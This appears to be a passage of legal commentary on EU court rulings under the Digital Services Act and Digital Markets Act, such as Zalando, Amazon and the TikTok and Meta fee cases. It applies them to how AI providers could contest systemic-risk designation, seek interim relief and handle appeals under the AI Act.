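The DSA's threshold is 45 million "active recipients", the people who use a service or see its content in an average month. Zalando, a Berlin-based fashion retailer, reported about 83 million for its website in early 2023, and the Commission designated it that April. Zalando sells its own stock on the site, which made up 61% of its business according to Euronews (2025), and also lets other retailers sell there through its Partner Programme. The DSA's rules for online platforms cover only the Partner Programme, because an online platform is a service that stores and publishes information supplied by others. Zalando estimated that about 30 million people used that part of the site, so it argued in Case T-348/23 that it was below the threshold.

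On 3 September 2025 the General Court accepted the distinction but dismissed the action. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), the relevant users were those who had seen the partners' information, but Zalando could not distinguish them from other users. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, the site showed both offers on one page with the same text and photos, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million users as having seen the partners' information.

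Zalando had calculated its 30 million from the partners' share of the value of sales. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that this was the wrong measure because people count as recipients whether or not they buy anything. If partners supplied 40% of the products, and a visitor looked at ten products at random, the chance of seeing none from a partner would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Almost every visitor would therefore count as a recipient, even if partners made only 40% of the sales.

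The DSA requires the company to publish its own user numbers, so the company bears the risk of poor records. The General Court held that the company must choose a reliable method that doesn't underestimate those numbers. Zalando could have left out people who saw only its own products if it had been able to identify them, but its page design prevented this.

An AI provider near 10^25 operations could have the same problem with compute. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow providers to exclude failed experiments from the total. Suppose a provider's chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations during a project, and it attributes 4 × 10^24 of them to discarded experiments, which leaves 9 × 10^24. If its logs don't show which job belonged to which experiment, the Commission could cite *Zalando* and count all 1.3 × 10^25. An estimate based on the share of the budget spent on experiments would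 be as weak as Zalando's sales figures. The provider should label its training jobs as it runs them.

*Zalando* is less useful to the Commission in disputes over the user numbers in Annex XIII. The AI Act doesn't require providers to publish how many business users they have, so the Commission would have to ask them for the figure before it could hold gaps in their records against them.

### Unclear rules and unequal counts

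Zalando also argued that the DSA's designation rules were themselves unlawful, partly because nobody knew exactly how to count users. The DSA allows the Commission to set a counting method in a delegated act. This is a binding measure that supplements a law, and the European Parliament or the Council can block it. The Commission had never adopted one, although the DMA contains detailed rules for counting a similar group of users.

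The judges held that legal certainty requires clear and precise rules, but not rules that remove all doubt. Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025) reported that the judges considered some uncertainty unavoidable in a definition that has to fit both social networks and shops. According to A&L Goodbody, neither the missing delegated act nor the DMA's greater detail changed their view.

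Zalando also complained of unequal treatment and criticised how other companies counted their users. The court answered that several of these differences suggested that other companies had failed to comply with the DSA, not that the law was defective. On proportionality, Zalando argued that user numbers were a poor way to identify dangerous platforms. The court replied that the criterion was not manifestly inappropriate, because a marketplace of this size can expose a significant part of the EU's population to dangerous or illegal products.

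After the judgment, Zalando repeated that its curated shop posed no systemic risk. Even if that is true, the DSA has no rebuttal procedure in which the company could prove it. An AI provider has such a procedure and should make these arguments there.

### How Meta and TikTok won on fees

The Commission charges very large platforms and search engines an annual supervisory fee, which must be proportionate to each service's user numbers. Companies counted their users in different ways, and some kept their figures confidential, so the Commission calculated the numbers for the 2023 fee itself. It used data from two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and attached a description of its method to every fee decision. Meta (Case T-55/24) and TikTok (Case T-58/24) sued, and on 10 September 2025, a week after *Zalando*, the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and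 TikTok.

TikTok first argued that the Commission had to use the numbers the companies reported. The court rejected this. The fee depends on how large each service is relative to the others, so the Commission had good reason to count them all the same way. The rules also let it use "any other information available" to it.

TikTok won because the Commission set out its method for counting users in the wrong type of act. Article 43(4) of the DSA requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for calculating fees in a delegated act. The Commission adopted one in March 2023, but for user numbers it only listed three possible data sources. The counting method was in an annex to the fee decisions, which are implementing acts, so the Parliament and the Council never had the chance to object to it. The court held that the user count was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee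 and that the counting method therefore belonged in the delegated act.

The Commission called the annex only an explanation of its reasoning, but the judges considered it a general document meant for all providers. The Commission also said it would have to keep updating a detailed delegated act. The judges pointed out that the DSA's preamble gives market and technical developments as the reason for using delegated acts.

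The companies did not get their money back immediately. The court had found no error affecting their duty to pay, so it kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

Commentators disagree about whether the court approved the use of outside data. de la Vega (2025), in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, concludes that it did. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, report that the judges left open whether relying on such data is fair. Both are partly right, because the court held that the Commission may use outside data but did not examine TikTok's complaints that the method the Commission used departed from the legal definition of a user and discriminated between platforms.

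The lack of a delegated act did not invalidate Zalando's designation, but a week later it led the court to annul the Commission's fee decisions. The wording of the DSA explains most of the difference, because the Commission "may" adopt a counting method for designations but "shall" adopt a method for fees. Zalando's designation also used the total that the company itself had reported, whereas the Commission calculated the fees from its own figures.

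### Whether the compute guidelines have the same flaw

The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts that change the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks and indicators under Article 51(3), and that update the Annex XIII criteria under Article 52(4). The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to either kind of act. But the detailed rules on which operations count towards the threshold are in the July 2025 guidelines, which neither institution could block.

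A model might exceed 10^25 operations only because the guidelines include the compute used to generate synthetic data that the provider later discarded. The provider could cite *TikTok* to argue that the count is an essential element of the threshold, that the guidelines are a general document addressed to the whole industry, and that the Commission therefore needed a delegated act. It could add that Article 53(5) of the AI Act provides a legal basis for one, since it empowers the Commission to set out how providers should measure and calculate certain items in their technical documentation, including training compute. It would be strange if training compute had different meanings in the documentation and under Article 51.

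The Commission has a good answer. Article 53(5) permits a delegated act but does not require one, and *Zalando* shows that the Commission can designate a company without having used such a power. Article 51(3) uses the word "shall", but it concerns the level of the threshold, not the method of counting towards it.

Guidelines also don't bind the court. The fee method determined what TikTok owed, but in an AI case the judges would decide for themselves whether discarded synthetic data counts under the Act. If it does, the Commission could have reached the same result without guidelines. If it doesn't, the provider wins because the Commission misapplied Article 51, so it doesn't need the argument about legal form.

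That argument is more useful where the guidelines set a number that cannot be derived from the Act, such as the one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission describes this fraction as an indicative criterion. If the Commission applied it mechanically and refused to consider how little the modification had changed the model, the company could argue that the Commission had turned guidance into a binding rule without following the procedure for making one.

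A provider should therefore argue first that the Act does not count the disputed operations, and only in the alternative that the Commission needed a delegated act to count them. If it wins only on the alternative argument, the Commission could adopt the same rule by delegated act and try again to designate the model.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, its first designation of an AI chatbot under the DSA. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the decision relied on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* specifies that these were users of ChatGPT search, which looks for information on the web. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes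 the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that the figure covered the six months to March 2026.

OpenAI would gain little from disputing the count, because it would have to show that more than 70% of its declared users should not have been counted. It could more plausibly argue that ChatGPT is not a search engine. The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that searches, in principle, all websites in response to a query and returns results in any format. OpenAI could say that a chatbot writes its own answer and does not act as an intermediary for other people's information.

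Zalando similarly argued that editing its partners' product descriptions and photos made it more than an intermediary. The General Court held that the information still came at least partly from the sellers. The Commission could say the same of an answer that ChatGPT compiles from websites, although a chatbot usually rewrites its sources much more heavily than Zalando did.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has sued. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a summary of the law and its litigation, does not list OpenAI among the companies challenging their designations, but it was last updated on 18 October. If OpenAI received the decision on 31 August, it had until 10 November to sue, and the Official Journal usually announces new cases some weeks after they are filed.

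The designation covers ChatGPT's search service and does not determine the AI Act status of the models behind it. But if the Commission assessed one of those models under Annex XIII, OpenAI would find it hard to deny that the model had wide reach.

### Amazon's case against the DSA

In Case T-367/23, Amazon argued that the law behind its designation breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 277 TFEU allows this argument, known as a plea of illegality. Amazon did not dispute its user numbers, and had itself published a figure above 45 million for its online store.

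The Commission objected that Amazon was in fact challenging the duties in Articles 34 to 43 of the DSA, which the designation decision had not applied. But the General Court considered Amazon's plea in its judgment of 19 November 2025, because the plea challenged Article 33(1) and the designation depended on that article. Article 33(1) makes the duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million users, so Amazon could argue that it was unlawful because of the burdens it triggered.

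Apple's later plea under the DMA failed because Apple attacked one of the duties directly. An AI provider should follow Amazon and argue that Article 51 of the AI Act is unlawful insofar as it subjects the model to the duties in Article 55. The provider might then be able to contest those duties in its first case, without waiting for the Commission to enforce them. The Commission could still object that Article 51 only classifies models, whereas Article 33(1) of the DSA expressly applies that act's duties.

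#### The legislature's discretion

Amazon persuaded the court that the DSA's duties interfere with its freedom to conduct a business, because they can be expensive, affect how a company organises itself and require complex technical solutions. The same is surely true of Article 55's duties. But interference is lawful if it is proportionate. The legislature has broad discretion over political, economic and social choices, so the court would find a breach only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim.

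Amazon argued that a risk can be systemic only where businesses are interconnected, as in banking, where one firm can bring down others. It said online shops are not connected in this way. The court answered that the DSA covers risks to society as a whole, which a single service can create if it reaches enough people. An AI developer would almost certainly lose with the same argument, since the AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, its reach and the scale of the possible harm.

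Amazon also denied that a shop could spread political or other harmful content. The judges pointed to its own advertising terms, which prohibited political campaigning and religious advocacy, among other things. An AI developer's published safety policy could be used against it in the same way. A company that has explained how it prevents people from using its model to make weapons would struggle to argue that the risk is imaginary. The judges also rejected Amazon's argument that it already checked its store effectively, because a store of that size could still expose many people to illegal content in the future.

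Amazon and a German retail association that supported it argued that the legislature could have used less burdensome alternatives, such as qualitative criteria or a presumption that companies could rebut, as in the DMA. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it proposed the DSA, but expected case-by-case assessments to be slower, more expensive and less certain. The court held that the existence of a less restrictive option does not by itself make a law unlawful, and that these options would in any case have delayed the duties and used up the Commission's resources.

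This part of the judgment is especially discouraging for AI providers because the AI Act already contains both alternatives. A provider can rebut the 10^25 presumption, and Annex XIII consists largely of qualitative criteria. If the DSA's rigid threshold is lawful, the AI Act's more flexible one should be easier to defend.

#### Costs and comparisons

Amazon criticised the Commission's impact assessment for underestimating the costs of the DSA. The court replied that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment and is not bound by one. After *Amazon*, an AI provider is unlikely to succeed by objecting that the legislature added the compute threshold to the AI Act after the Commission's 2021 proposal and impact assessment, neither of which contained it.

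Amazon's evidence on costs was weak. It said that the duties required complex changes to its computer systems but did not estimate their cost. Its economic study cited research from 1953 to show that a public archive of advertisements would let competitors copy successful campaigns, and the judges doubted that the research applied to online platforms. An AI provider arguing that Article 55 is disproportionate should submit figures for the cost of evaluations, security and staff, although the court added that consumer protection can justify even significant costs.

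Amazon based its equal-treatment argument on comparisons with smaller marketplaces and with retailers that sell only their own goods. The court accepted the distinction based on size because a larger platform can expose more people to illegal content. Retailers differed because they know what they publish, whereas millions of outside sellers supply information to Amazon's store. The legislature would have breached equal treatment only if these distinctions had been arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate.

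The pleas based on property, freedom of expression and confidentiality also failed. Amazon's confidentiality argument concerned duties to publish advertising data and share other data with researchers. An AI provider would have a weaker argument, because Article 55 mostly requires it to give information to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets.

### The appeals

Zalando and Amazon have both appealed to the Court of Justice (C-724/25 P and C-40/26 P), and Peers listed both appeals as pending on 18 October 2026. The Commission has also appealed in Amazon's case (C-47/26 P), even though it won. The main argument it lost was that Amazon's plea was inadmissible, so its appeal is probably about that. If so, the Court of Justice may decide how far a company challenging its designation can also contest the duties that follow from it.

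Other platforms have not succeeded so far either. In October 2026, the General Court rejected a challenge by Stripchat, a pornography site, although the Commission had already dropped the site's designation. Cases brought by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos were still pending.

### A plea against the 10^25 threshold

A provider can contest the 10^25 threshold under Article 277 only when it challenges a decision that applies the threshold, such as one rejecting its rebuttal or designating a model that it should have notified. A designation under Annex XIII does not depend on the threshold, so an Article 277 plea against the threshold would not help there.

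A successful challenge to the threshold would also have limited effect. Article 51(2) creates only a presumption. Without it, a model with high-impact capabilities would still have systemic-risk status under Article 51(1)(a), but the Commission would have to establish those capabilities itself. The court would disapply the threshold only in the case before it, leaving it in the Act.

The provider's best argument is that training compute is only a proxy for danger and is loosely connected with capability. The threshold can therefore cover a weak, inefficiently trained model and miss a stronger distilled one. The provider could cite Anthropic's disclosures about its Claude models in support. In the DSA cases, by contrast, the judges found the user threshold reasonable because the number of users directly measured how many people a platform could expose to harm.

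A provider can rebut the presumption if the compute threshold wrongly captures its model, and the Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII if the threshold wrongly misses it. The recitals also acknowledge that the threshold will need adjusting. A plea that the threshold is manifestly inappropriate therefore has little chance of success.

The threshold's age doesn't help a provider's challenge much either. EU courts normally judge legislation by what the legislature knew when it adopted the law, and in 2024 few models had used enough compute to reach the threshold. A provider would have to argue that a threshold can become unlawful as technology advances. The Commission could answer that the legislature planned for this by providing for updates in Article 51(3).

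The plea may still be worth including because it could support the provider's other arguments. To defend the threshold, the Commission, and probably the Parliament and the Council as interveners, would have to emphasise that providers can rebut the presumption. The provider could then argue that rebuttal must be realistically possible, and that the Commission cannot set a standard of proof that almost no model could meet.

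Article 51(3) offers another way to attack an outdated threshold, because it provides that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. In *Sweden v Commission*, Case T-521/14, the General Court held in 2015 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. The law in that case set a fixed deadline, but "when necessary" lets the Commission argue that an update isn't needed yet. A company would also have trouble establishing standing to demand a general rule, so a sympathetic member state would be a better applicant.

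If the Commission adopts a new threshold or new benchmarks by delegated act, providers will have a rule that is easier to challenge. A delegated act is not legislation, so a provider it directly affects can challenge it within the usual time limit without showing individual concern, as long as the act needs no implementing measures. The Commission might argue that its decisions on rebuttals are such measures, but a provider could reply that models acquire systemic-risk status automatically.

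The Commission would also have less freedom than the legislature had when it chose 10^25. It would have to stay within the purpose of Article 51(3), and the court could check whether it had considered all the relevant evidence. The titanium dioxide classification that the General Court annulled was a delegated regulation too. A provider could ask, for example, whether the Commission had considered how much less compute developers now need to reach a given level of capability.

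## Interim relief and the length of proceedings

A provider that sues over its model's systemic-risk status still has to carry out the Article 55 duties while the case is pending. Under Article 278 TFEU, an action does not suspend the decision it challenges, because EU law presumes that the institutions' acts are lawful. The same article lets the court suspend a decision in exceptional cases, and Article 279 lets it order other interim measures. At least five companies designated under the DMA or the DSA have asked for a suspension. Only Amazon won one, and it lost that suspension on appeal six months later.

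### What the applicant has to show

The president of the General Court normally decides these requests alone, often without a hearing. The applicant files the request separately from its main action, and the request must itself contain the essential facts and arguments. It has to satisfy three conditions:

1. The applicant needs a prima facie case. At least one of its arguments in the main action must appear not unfounded, for example because it raises a difficult legal question with no obvious answer.
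2. The request must be urgent. The applicant has to show that it will probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
3. The balance of interests must favour suspension. The judge compares the applicant's interest in a suspension with the interest in applying the decision immediately.

Most applicants can meet the first condition, especially when the law is new. Urgency is harder to show, even for governments. In September 2026 Poland failed to get the provisional application of the EU's trade agreement with the Mercosur countries suspended, although it had warned of risks to health and farmers' incomes. *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports that Poland had not sufficiently demonstrated serious and irreparable damage.

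### Financial losses

EU judges rarely treat financial loss as irreparable, because the applicant can claim damages if it wins. They make exceptions if the loss threatens the applicant's survival before judgment, if the applicant would permanently lose a large market share, or if the loss is impossible to quantify. They also consider the finances of the applicant's whole corporate group.

In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (order of 27 September 2023), the president of the EU General Court refused to suspend Amazon's duty under the DSA to let shoppers switch off personalised recommendations. Amazon had predicted that shoppers who did so would see irrelevant products, blame Amazon and shop elsewhere, costing it between USD 500 million and USD 3.8 billion. The president found it uncertain that they would leave, because Amazon could explain to them what they would lose. Amazon could not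 call the loss unquantifiable because it had estimated it, and it did not claim that its survival was at risk.

ByteDance made a similar claim about the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to obtain users' consent before combining their data across services. It argued that this requirement could stop it from using TikTok's data to enter a new market, and that the harm could be "existential". The president of the EU General Court rejected the claim on 9 February 2024 (*Order of the President of the General Court*). ByteDance had assumed without evidence that many users would refuse consent, and had supplied almost no financial figures. It had also not asked the Commission to suspend the requirement, which the DMA allows when a duty threatens the viability of a gatekeeper's EU business.

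In *Aylo Freesites v Commission* (2024), Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, had a more plausible argument because advertising brought in 99% of the site's revenue. It argued that a public archive of its advertisements would drive away advertisers, then the people who make the videos, and then viewers. But it did not say how much revenue it would lose or submit its group's accounts, so the president of the EU General Court found no irreparable financial harm on this point.

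### Disclosure of business secrets

Companies have come closest to obtaining a suspension when a law required them to publish confidential information. Amazon had to publish a searchable archive showing who had advertised on its store, for how long and to whom, and how many people the ads reached. The president suspended publication in September 2023, but Amazon still had to compile the archive. Once the archive was published, competitors could learn from Amazon's customers' advertising strategies, and a later judgment could not undo the disclosure.

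The Commission appealed, and on 27 March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice cancelled the suspension in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe*, holding that the General Court's president had relied on new arguments from Amazon without letting the Commission answer them. The vice-president then decided the request afresh and accepted that Amazon would probably suffer irreparable harm, because nobody could identify everyone who had read the archive and so a court could not calculate the damages later.

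Amazon lost on the balance of interests. Even without a suspension, an annulment would still be useful to Amazon, which could then close its advertising archive and keep future campaigns secret. Advertising made up only 7% of its revenue, and its existence was not in danger. A suspension, however, could delay the full effect of an important law for several years and give Amazon lighter duties than other very large platforms. The Commission did not have to show that a suspension would permanently defeat the law's aims.

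The General Court's president applied the same reasoning to Aylo in July 2024, finding irreparable harm from the disclosure but refusing a suspension. Aylo had also argued that the archive would name performers who advertised on Pornhub and expose them to harassment. It estimated that 20% of its advertisers were individuals. A&L Goodbody's *EU Courts again refuse interim measures to suspend DSA obligations* (2024) explains that this argument failed on appeal because Aylo had described the financial harm to itself if performers left, and had not argued in its case for urgency that the performers would suffer serious and irreparable harm.

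WebGroup, the company behind XVideos, lost ten days after Aylo for much the same reasons, in an order available on BAILII. Its appeal failed in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed appeal*. Digital Policy Alert's *NKL Associates lawsuit against the European Commission* records that the General Court had refused NKL Associates' request concerning XNXX earlier that month.

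ByteDance had not even shown that disclosure was likely. The DMA required it to give the Commission an audited description of how TikTok profiles its users, and to publish an overview. The president noted that the full description would go only to authorities bound by professional secrecy. He also noted that ByteDance would write the overview itself and could leave out business secrets. ByteDance had also not specified which information was sensitive or what a rival could do with it.

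Judges are more willing to stop a single disclosure that would make a later judgment pointless. In 2016 the chemicals company Evonik Degussa obtained an order preventing the Commission from publishing a fuller version of a cartel decision while the company's appeal was pending. IEU Monitoring reports that in February 2025 the vice-president suspended the Commission's obligation to name the officials who had negotiated Covid-19 vaccine purchases. In Amazon's case, the vice-president distinguished the archive from disclosures like Evonik's because the archive needed constant updating, so an annulment could still protect later information.

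### Applying the test to the AI Act

A provider on the automatic path may have trouble finding anything to suspend. It cannot ask for interim measures while the Commission is considering its rebuttal, because such a request must accompany a court action and there is not yet a decision to challenge. Even after the Commission rejects the rebuttal, EU judges normally don't suspend a refusal, since this would not give the applicant what it had asked for. The model would still have its status under Article 51. The provider would have to ask for a different measure, such as an order that the Commission not enforce Article 55 until judgment. A designation under Annex XIII is easier to suspend because the duties come from the decision itself.

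Urgency also depends on when the duties start. A provider whose model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, so it would struggle to show imminent harm much before then.

#### The cost of evaluations

Evaluation costs are the least promising harm to claim, because a provider can add up its spending on staff, computing and outside testers and seek it later as damages. Those damages may be hard to win, but the vice-president held in Amazon's case that this difficulty does not by itself make a loss irreparable.

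A small developer might argue that the cost of complying with Article 55 would bankrupt it. If it had EUR 12 million in cash, no profits and compliance costs of EUR 5 million a year, it would spend about EUR 10.8 million on compliance over a 26-month case. It would need to prove these figures with accounts and explain why its shareholders could not help. The judge might also wonder how it had paid for training, since a run on 10,000 chips for 28 days uses 6.72 million chip-hours, which would cost more than EUR 13 million at EUR 2 an hour.

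#### Delayed release

Delay is a more serious commercial problem, because a model that is competitive in January may be outdated by the summer. But Article 55 doesn't require the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission could argue that any delay resulted from the provider's own planning. Lost sales are also a financial loss, so the provider would have to show that it could not win the customers back, for example because a large five-year public contract would be awarded before the court could rule.

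The argument would be stronger against an Article 93 order that restricts or withdraws the model, because that order would directly cause the lost sales. The provider could separately challenge the order and request its suspension. However, the Commission would presumably issue such an order only if it had serious safety concerns, which would weigh more heavily against a suspension.

#### Confidential safety documents

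Publication of confidential technical information is the harm most likely to count as irreparable. A safety report might reveal how a provider filters its training data, which attacks defeat its safeguards or how it protects the model's parameters. Once rivals or attackers have read this information, an annulment can't make it secret again.

But Article 55 mostly requires providers to give information to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential under Article 78. That information resembles the audited description in ByteDance's case, and a provider that merely fears a leak would probably lose as ByteDance did. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should publish summaries of their safety reports where necessary to address systemic risks, but they may remove sensitive commercial information.

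The provider would have its best chance of interim relief if the Commission decided to disclose a particular document despite the provider's objections, or to publish a designation decision that included the model's compute figures or test results. The provider should ask the judge to stop only that disclosure and leave the other duties in place. It should identify each passage it wants withheld, explain what a rival or attacker could do with it, and show that the information is not already public.

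#### The interest in public safety

Even a provider that proves irreparable harm could lose because of the risk to the public. If a suspension allowed a dangerous weakness to go undetected for two years, the harm could be far worse than that from a delay in publishing advertisements. The Commission would also object that rivals with similar models had to keep complying.

The provider could reply that suspending the duties would be safe because its model is well below the frontier. But that is the question in the main action, and an interim judge is unlikely to settle a dispute about benchmarks in a few weeks. The provider could make a suspension less risky by offering to continue its evaluations and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

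Public safety could favour a provider that wants to prevent the publication of dangerous information. A report that explains how testers bypassed a model's refusals to help with a pathogen could endanger third parties. In Amazon's case, the General Court's president considered harm to others only in the balance of interests, but Aylo lost its appeal because it had not raised the harm to performers when arguing urgency. A provider should therefore describe the danger to the public under both urgency and the balance of interests.

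#### Getting an order in time

ByteDance and Amazon each waited about 12 weeks for a first decision on interim measures, and Aylo waited four months. The DMA gives a newly designated gatekeeper six months to comply, and the DSA gives a platform four. The AI Act gives no such period, so an ordinary interim order could arrive months after the duties begin. The court's president can grant a provisional suspension while considering the request, even before hearing the Commission. Amazon obtained such a suspension 22 days after it applied.

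### How long the main cases take

| Case | Action filed | Judgment | Months | METR doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (expedited) | November 2023 | July 2024 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Zalando | June 2023 | September 2025 | 26 | 7.2 |
| Opera | July 2024 | September 2026 | 26 | 7.2 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | November 2025 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Meta | November 2023 | June 2026 | 31 | 8.6 |
| Apple | November 2023 | July 2026 | 32 | 8.9 |
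| ByteDance's appeal | September 2024 | Pending on 5 December 2026 | More than 26 | More than 7 |

Wolters Kluwer's *TikTok Raises the Ante Before the General Court* identified ByteDance, Meta and Apple as the only companies to challenge the first gatekeeper designations. All three sued in the same month, but ByteDance received its judgment almost two years before Meta. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reported Meta's partial victory on 3 June. Apple's judgment came five weeks later, on 8 July, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

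The last column shows how many times AI time horizons would double over the same period at the rate METR measured in November 2026, which was once every 3.6 months. If the best public model had a time horizon of 27 hours when the action began, the best one eight months later would have a time horizon of about 126 hours. After 26 months, it would be about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time human work. The trend may not last that long, but even at half that rate, time horizons would grow substantially before an ordinary case ended.

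This doesn't directly help the provider in court, because the judges assess the Commission's decision on the facts at the time it was made. But it does reduce what the provider can gain from the judgment. By then the provider may have withdrawn the model or replaced it with one that clearly has systemic-risk status. The Commission could argue that the provider no longer has an interest in the case, which EU courts require until judgment. The provider could answer that it wants damages or that the Commission might repeat the legal error with the provider's next model. The General Court ruled on the designation of Meta's Marketplace even after the Commission had repealed it.

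### The expedited procedure

ByteDance got its judgment in eight months because the General Court granted its request for an expedited procedure. An applicant makes this request in a separate document filed with its application. The judges consider how urgent the case is and whether it suits a quick decision. If they grant the request, they give the case priority, and the Commission normally has one month instead of two to submit its defence.

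In return for an expedited procedure, the applicant gives up much of the written procedure. It normally cannot file a reply to the Commission's defence, so it has to respond at the hearing. Under the court's practice rules, the application should also be about 25 pages instead of 50. An applicant can file a full version and mark the arguments and annexes it will drop if the court grants the request.

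This would suit an AI provider whose case depends on one or two legal points. It might argue, for example, that the Commission applied too strict a standard of proof or ignored a major change to the model. The judges could decide either point from a short file.

The expedited procedure is less suitable if the provider needs several expert reports, access to a competitor's test results or a court-appointed expert. Meta benefited from a slower case, because the judges' written question about the missing reasons came eight months after ByteDance had lost. Still, the court can rule quickly on technical evidence. In 2002 the Court of First Instance used the expedited procedure in Tetra Laval's case and annulled the merger prohibition less than a year after the Commission adopted it.

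A request for an expedited procedure can weaken a request for interim measures. The president rejected ByteDance's claim that rivals would take over the new market before judgment, partly because the court had already agreed to expedite the main case. Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Dismisses TikTok's Request for Interim Measures* notes that the president's order came a month before ByteDance had to comply with its main obligations. A faster judgment would be worth this disadvantage for most AI providers, because they are unlikely to obtain a suspension anyway. They also gain little from a slow case if they have to comply with Article 55 throughout.

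Even after an expedited first judgment, an appeal can delay the final outcome. ByteDance's appeal has already lasted more than three times as long as its case in the General Court, and TikTok has remained subject to the DMA throughout.

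## What follows a judgment, and the alternative of reassessment

When the General Court annuls a designation, the decision is void from the day the Commission adopted it and, legally, the provider never had the duties it imposed. Article 264 TFEU lets the court keep some of the decision's effects, and Article 266 obliges the Commission to take the measures the judgment requires. The Commission may still designate the same model again, so how much the provider gains by winning depends on why it won and how long the case took.

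### What the Commission can do after losing

The Commission has to follow the court's reasoning as well as the result. The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) annulled the decision setting TikTok's 2023 supervisory fee because the Commission hadn't set out its counting method in a delegated act. Under the judgment, the Commission had to adopt such an act before it could bill TikTok again for that year.

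If the court annuls a designation because the Commission gave inadequate reasons, the Commission can designate the model again with better ones. Desmarais and Hajdari point out in *EU court partially sides with Meta* that the Commission can still designate Marketplace again if its user numbers recover. A ruling on what the AI Act means is more useful to the provider. If the judges held that a capability does not belong to a model when it appears only with another company's tools, the provider could rely on that for its later models too.

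A long case can also make a second designation harder, because a new decision under Annex XIII would have to compare the model with the state of the art at that later date. In EU merger law, a provision quoted in the Court of Justice's *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2023) explicitly requires the Commission, after an annulment, to re-examine a merger "in the light of current market conditions". The AI Act has no such provision, but after a 26-month case many models would be too far behind the most advanced ones to be worth designating again.

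A provider on the automatic path gains less, because annulling the rejection of its rebuttal does not remove the model's status, which comes from Article 51. The rebuttal becomes pending again, the Commission has no deadline for its second answer, and it considers that the Article 55 duties apply in the meantime. The provider should send current test results and ask the Commission to use them. The guidelines refer to the state of the art at notification, but the Marketplace judgment supports using current facts unless the law sets an earlier date.

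The court also annuls only what the applicant asks it to annul. Meta contested two services and won on one, so its other designations stayed in force and each side paid its own costs. A decision covering two AI models could similarly be annulled for one and remain in force for the other.

Companies that did not sue do not benefit when another company wins. In the wood pulp case, several Swedish producers paid their fines without going to court, then asked for refunds after other producers won in 1993. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *AssiDomän Kraft* (C-310/97 P) that a decision becomes final for an addressee that does not challenge it in time, even if similar decisions turn out to be unlawful. An AI provider that is contesting its designation should therefore also challenge any fine it receives under Article 55, because the fine could otherwise stand even if the designation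 is annulled.

### When a void decision stays in force

In TikTok's fee case, the judges kept the annulled decisions in force partly because immediate refunds could have left the Commission without the money to supervise platforms. TikTok had argued that an annulment would not seriously harm the Commission.

In an AI case, the Commission would probably argue that a dangerous model should not go unsupervised while the Commission prepares a new decision. The TikTok fee case is only a partial precedent, because nobody doubted that TikTok owed some fee, whereas annulling a designation leaves open whether the provider has any Article 55 duties.

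The Commission would find more support in *Kadi and Al Barakaat*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2008. The court annulled the freezing of a Saudi businessman's assets because the EU had not told him the evidence against him. But it kept the freeze in place for up to three months, because the measure might still prove justified and he could otherwise have moved his money in the meantime. A provider that wins only because the Commission violated its right to be heard or gave inadequate reasons may likewise have to comply for some months longer. It could argue against such an extension by offering to continue its evaluations and incident reports voluntarily.

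### Appeals on points of law

Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice within two months and ten days of receiving the judgment. An appeal does not normally suspend the judgment, so a provider that wins an annulment is free of the designation even if the Commission appeals. The annulment of a regulation, however, takes effect only once the time for appealing has passed or the appeal has failed. The titanium dioxide classification therefore remained in force for more than two and a half years after the General Court annulled it. A delegated act with a new compute threshold would probably also remain in force during an appeal.

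The Court of Justice does not reconsider the facts unless the General Court distorted the evidence. In UPS's case, the Court of Justice held that a distortion must be obvious from the file, and that it is not enough to show that a document could be read differently. A provider might succeed if the judgment gave its model's score as 62% when the score in the test report was 26%, but it could not reargue what a score of 26% implies about the model's ability to help an attacker.

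A party can still raise legal questions on appeal, such as the standard of proof or the meaning of "match". If the appeal succeeds, the Court of Justice can decide the case itself or send it back to the General Court, which adds delay.

### Why damages are hard to win

Article 340 TFEU requires the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions cause. According to Agence Europe's *Restructuring of Banca Tercas*, a claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals, actual damage, and a causal link between the breach and the damage. An annulment establishes only that the decision was unlawful, which is not enough to meet these conditions.

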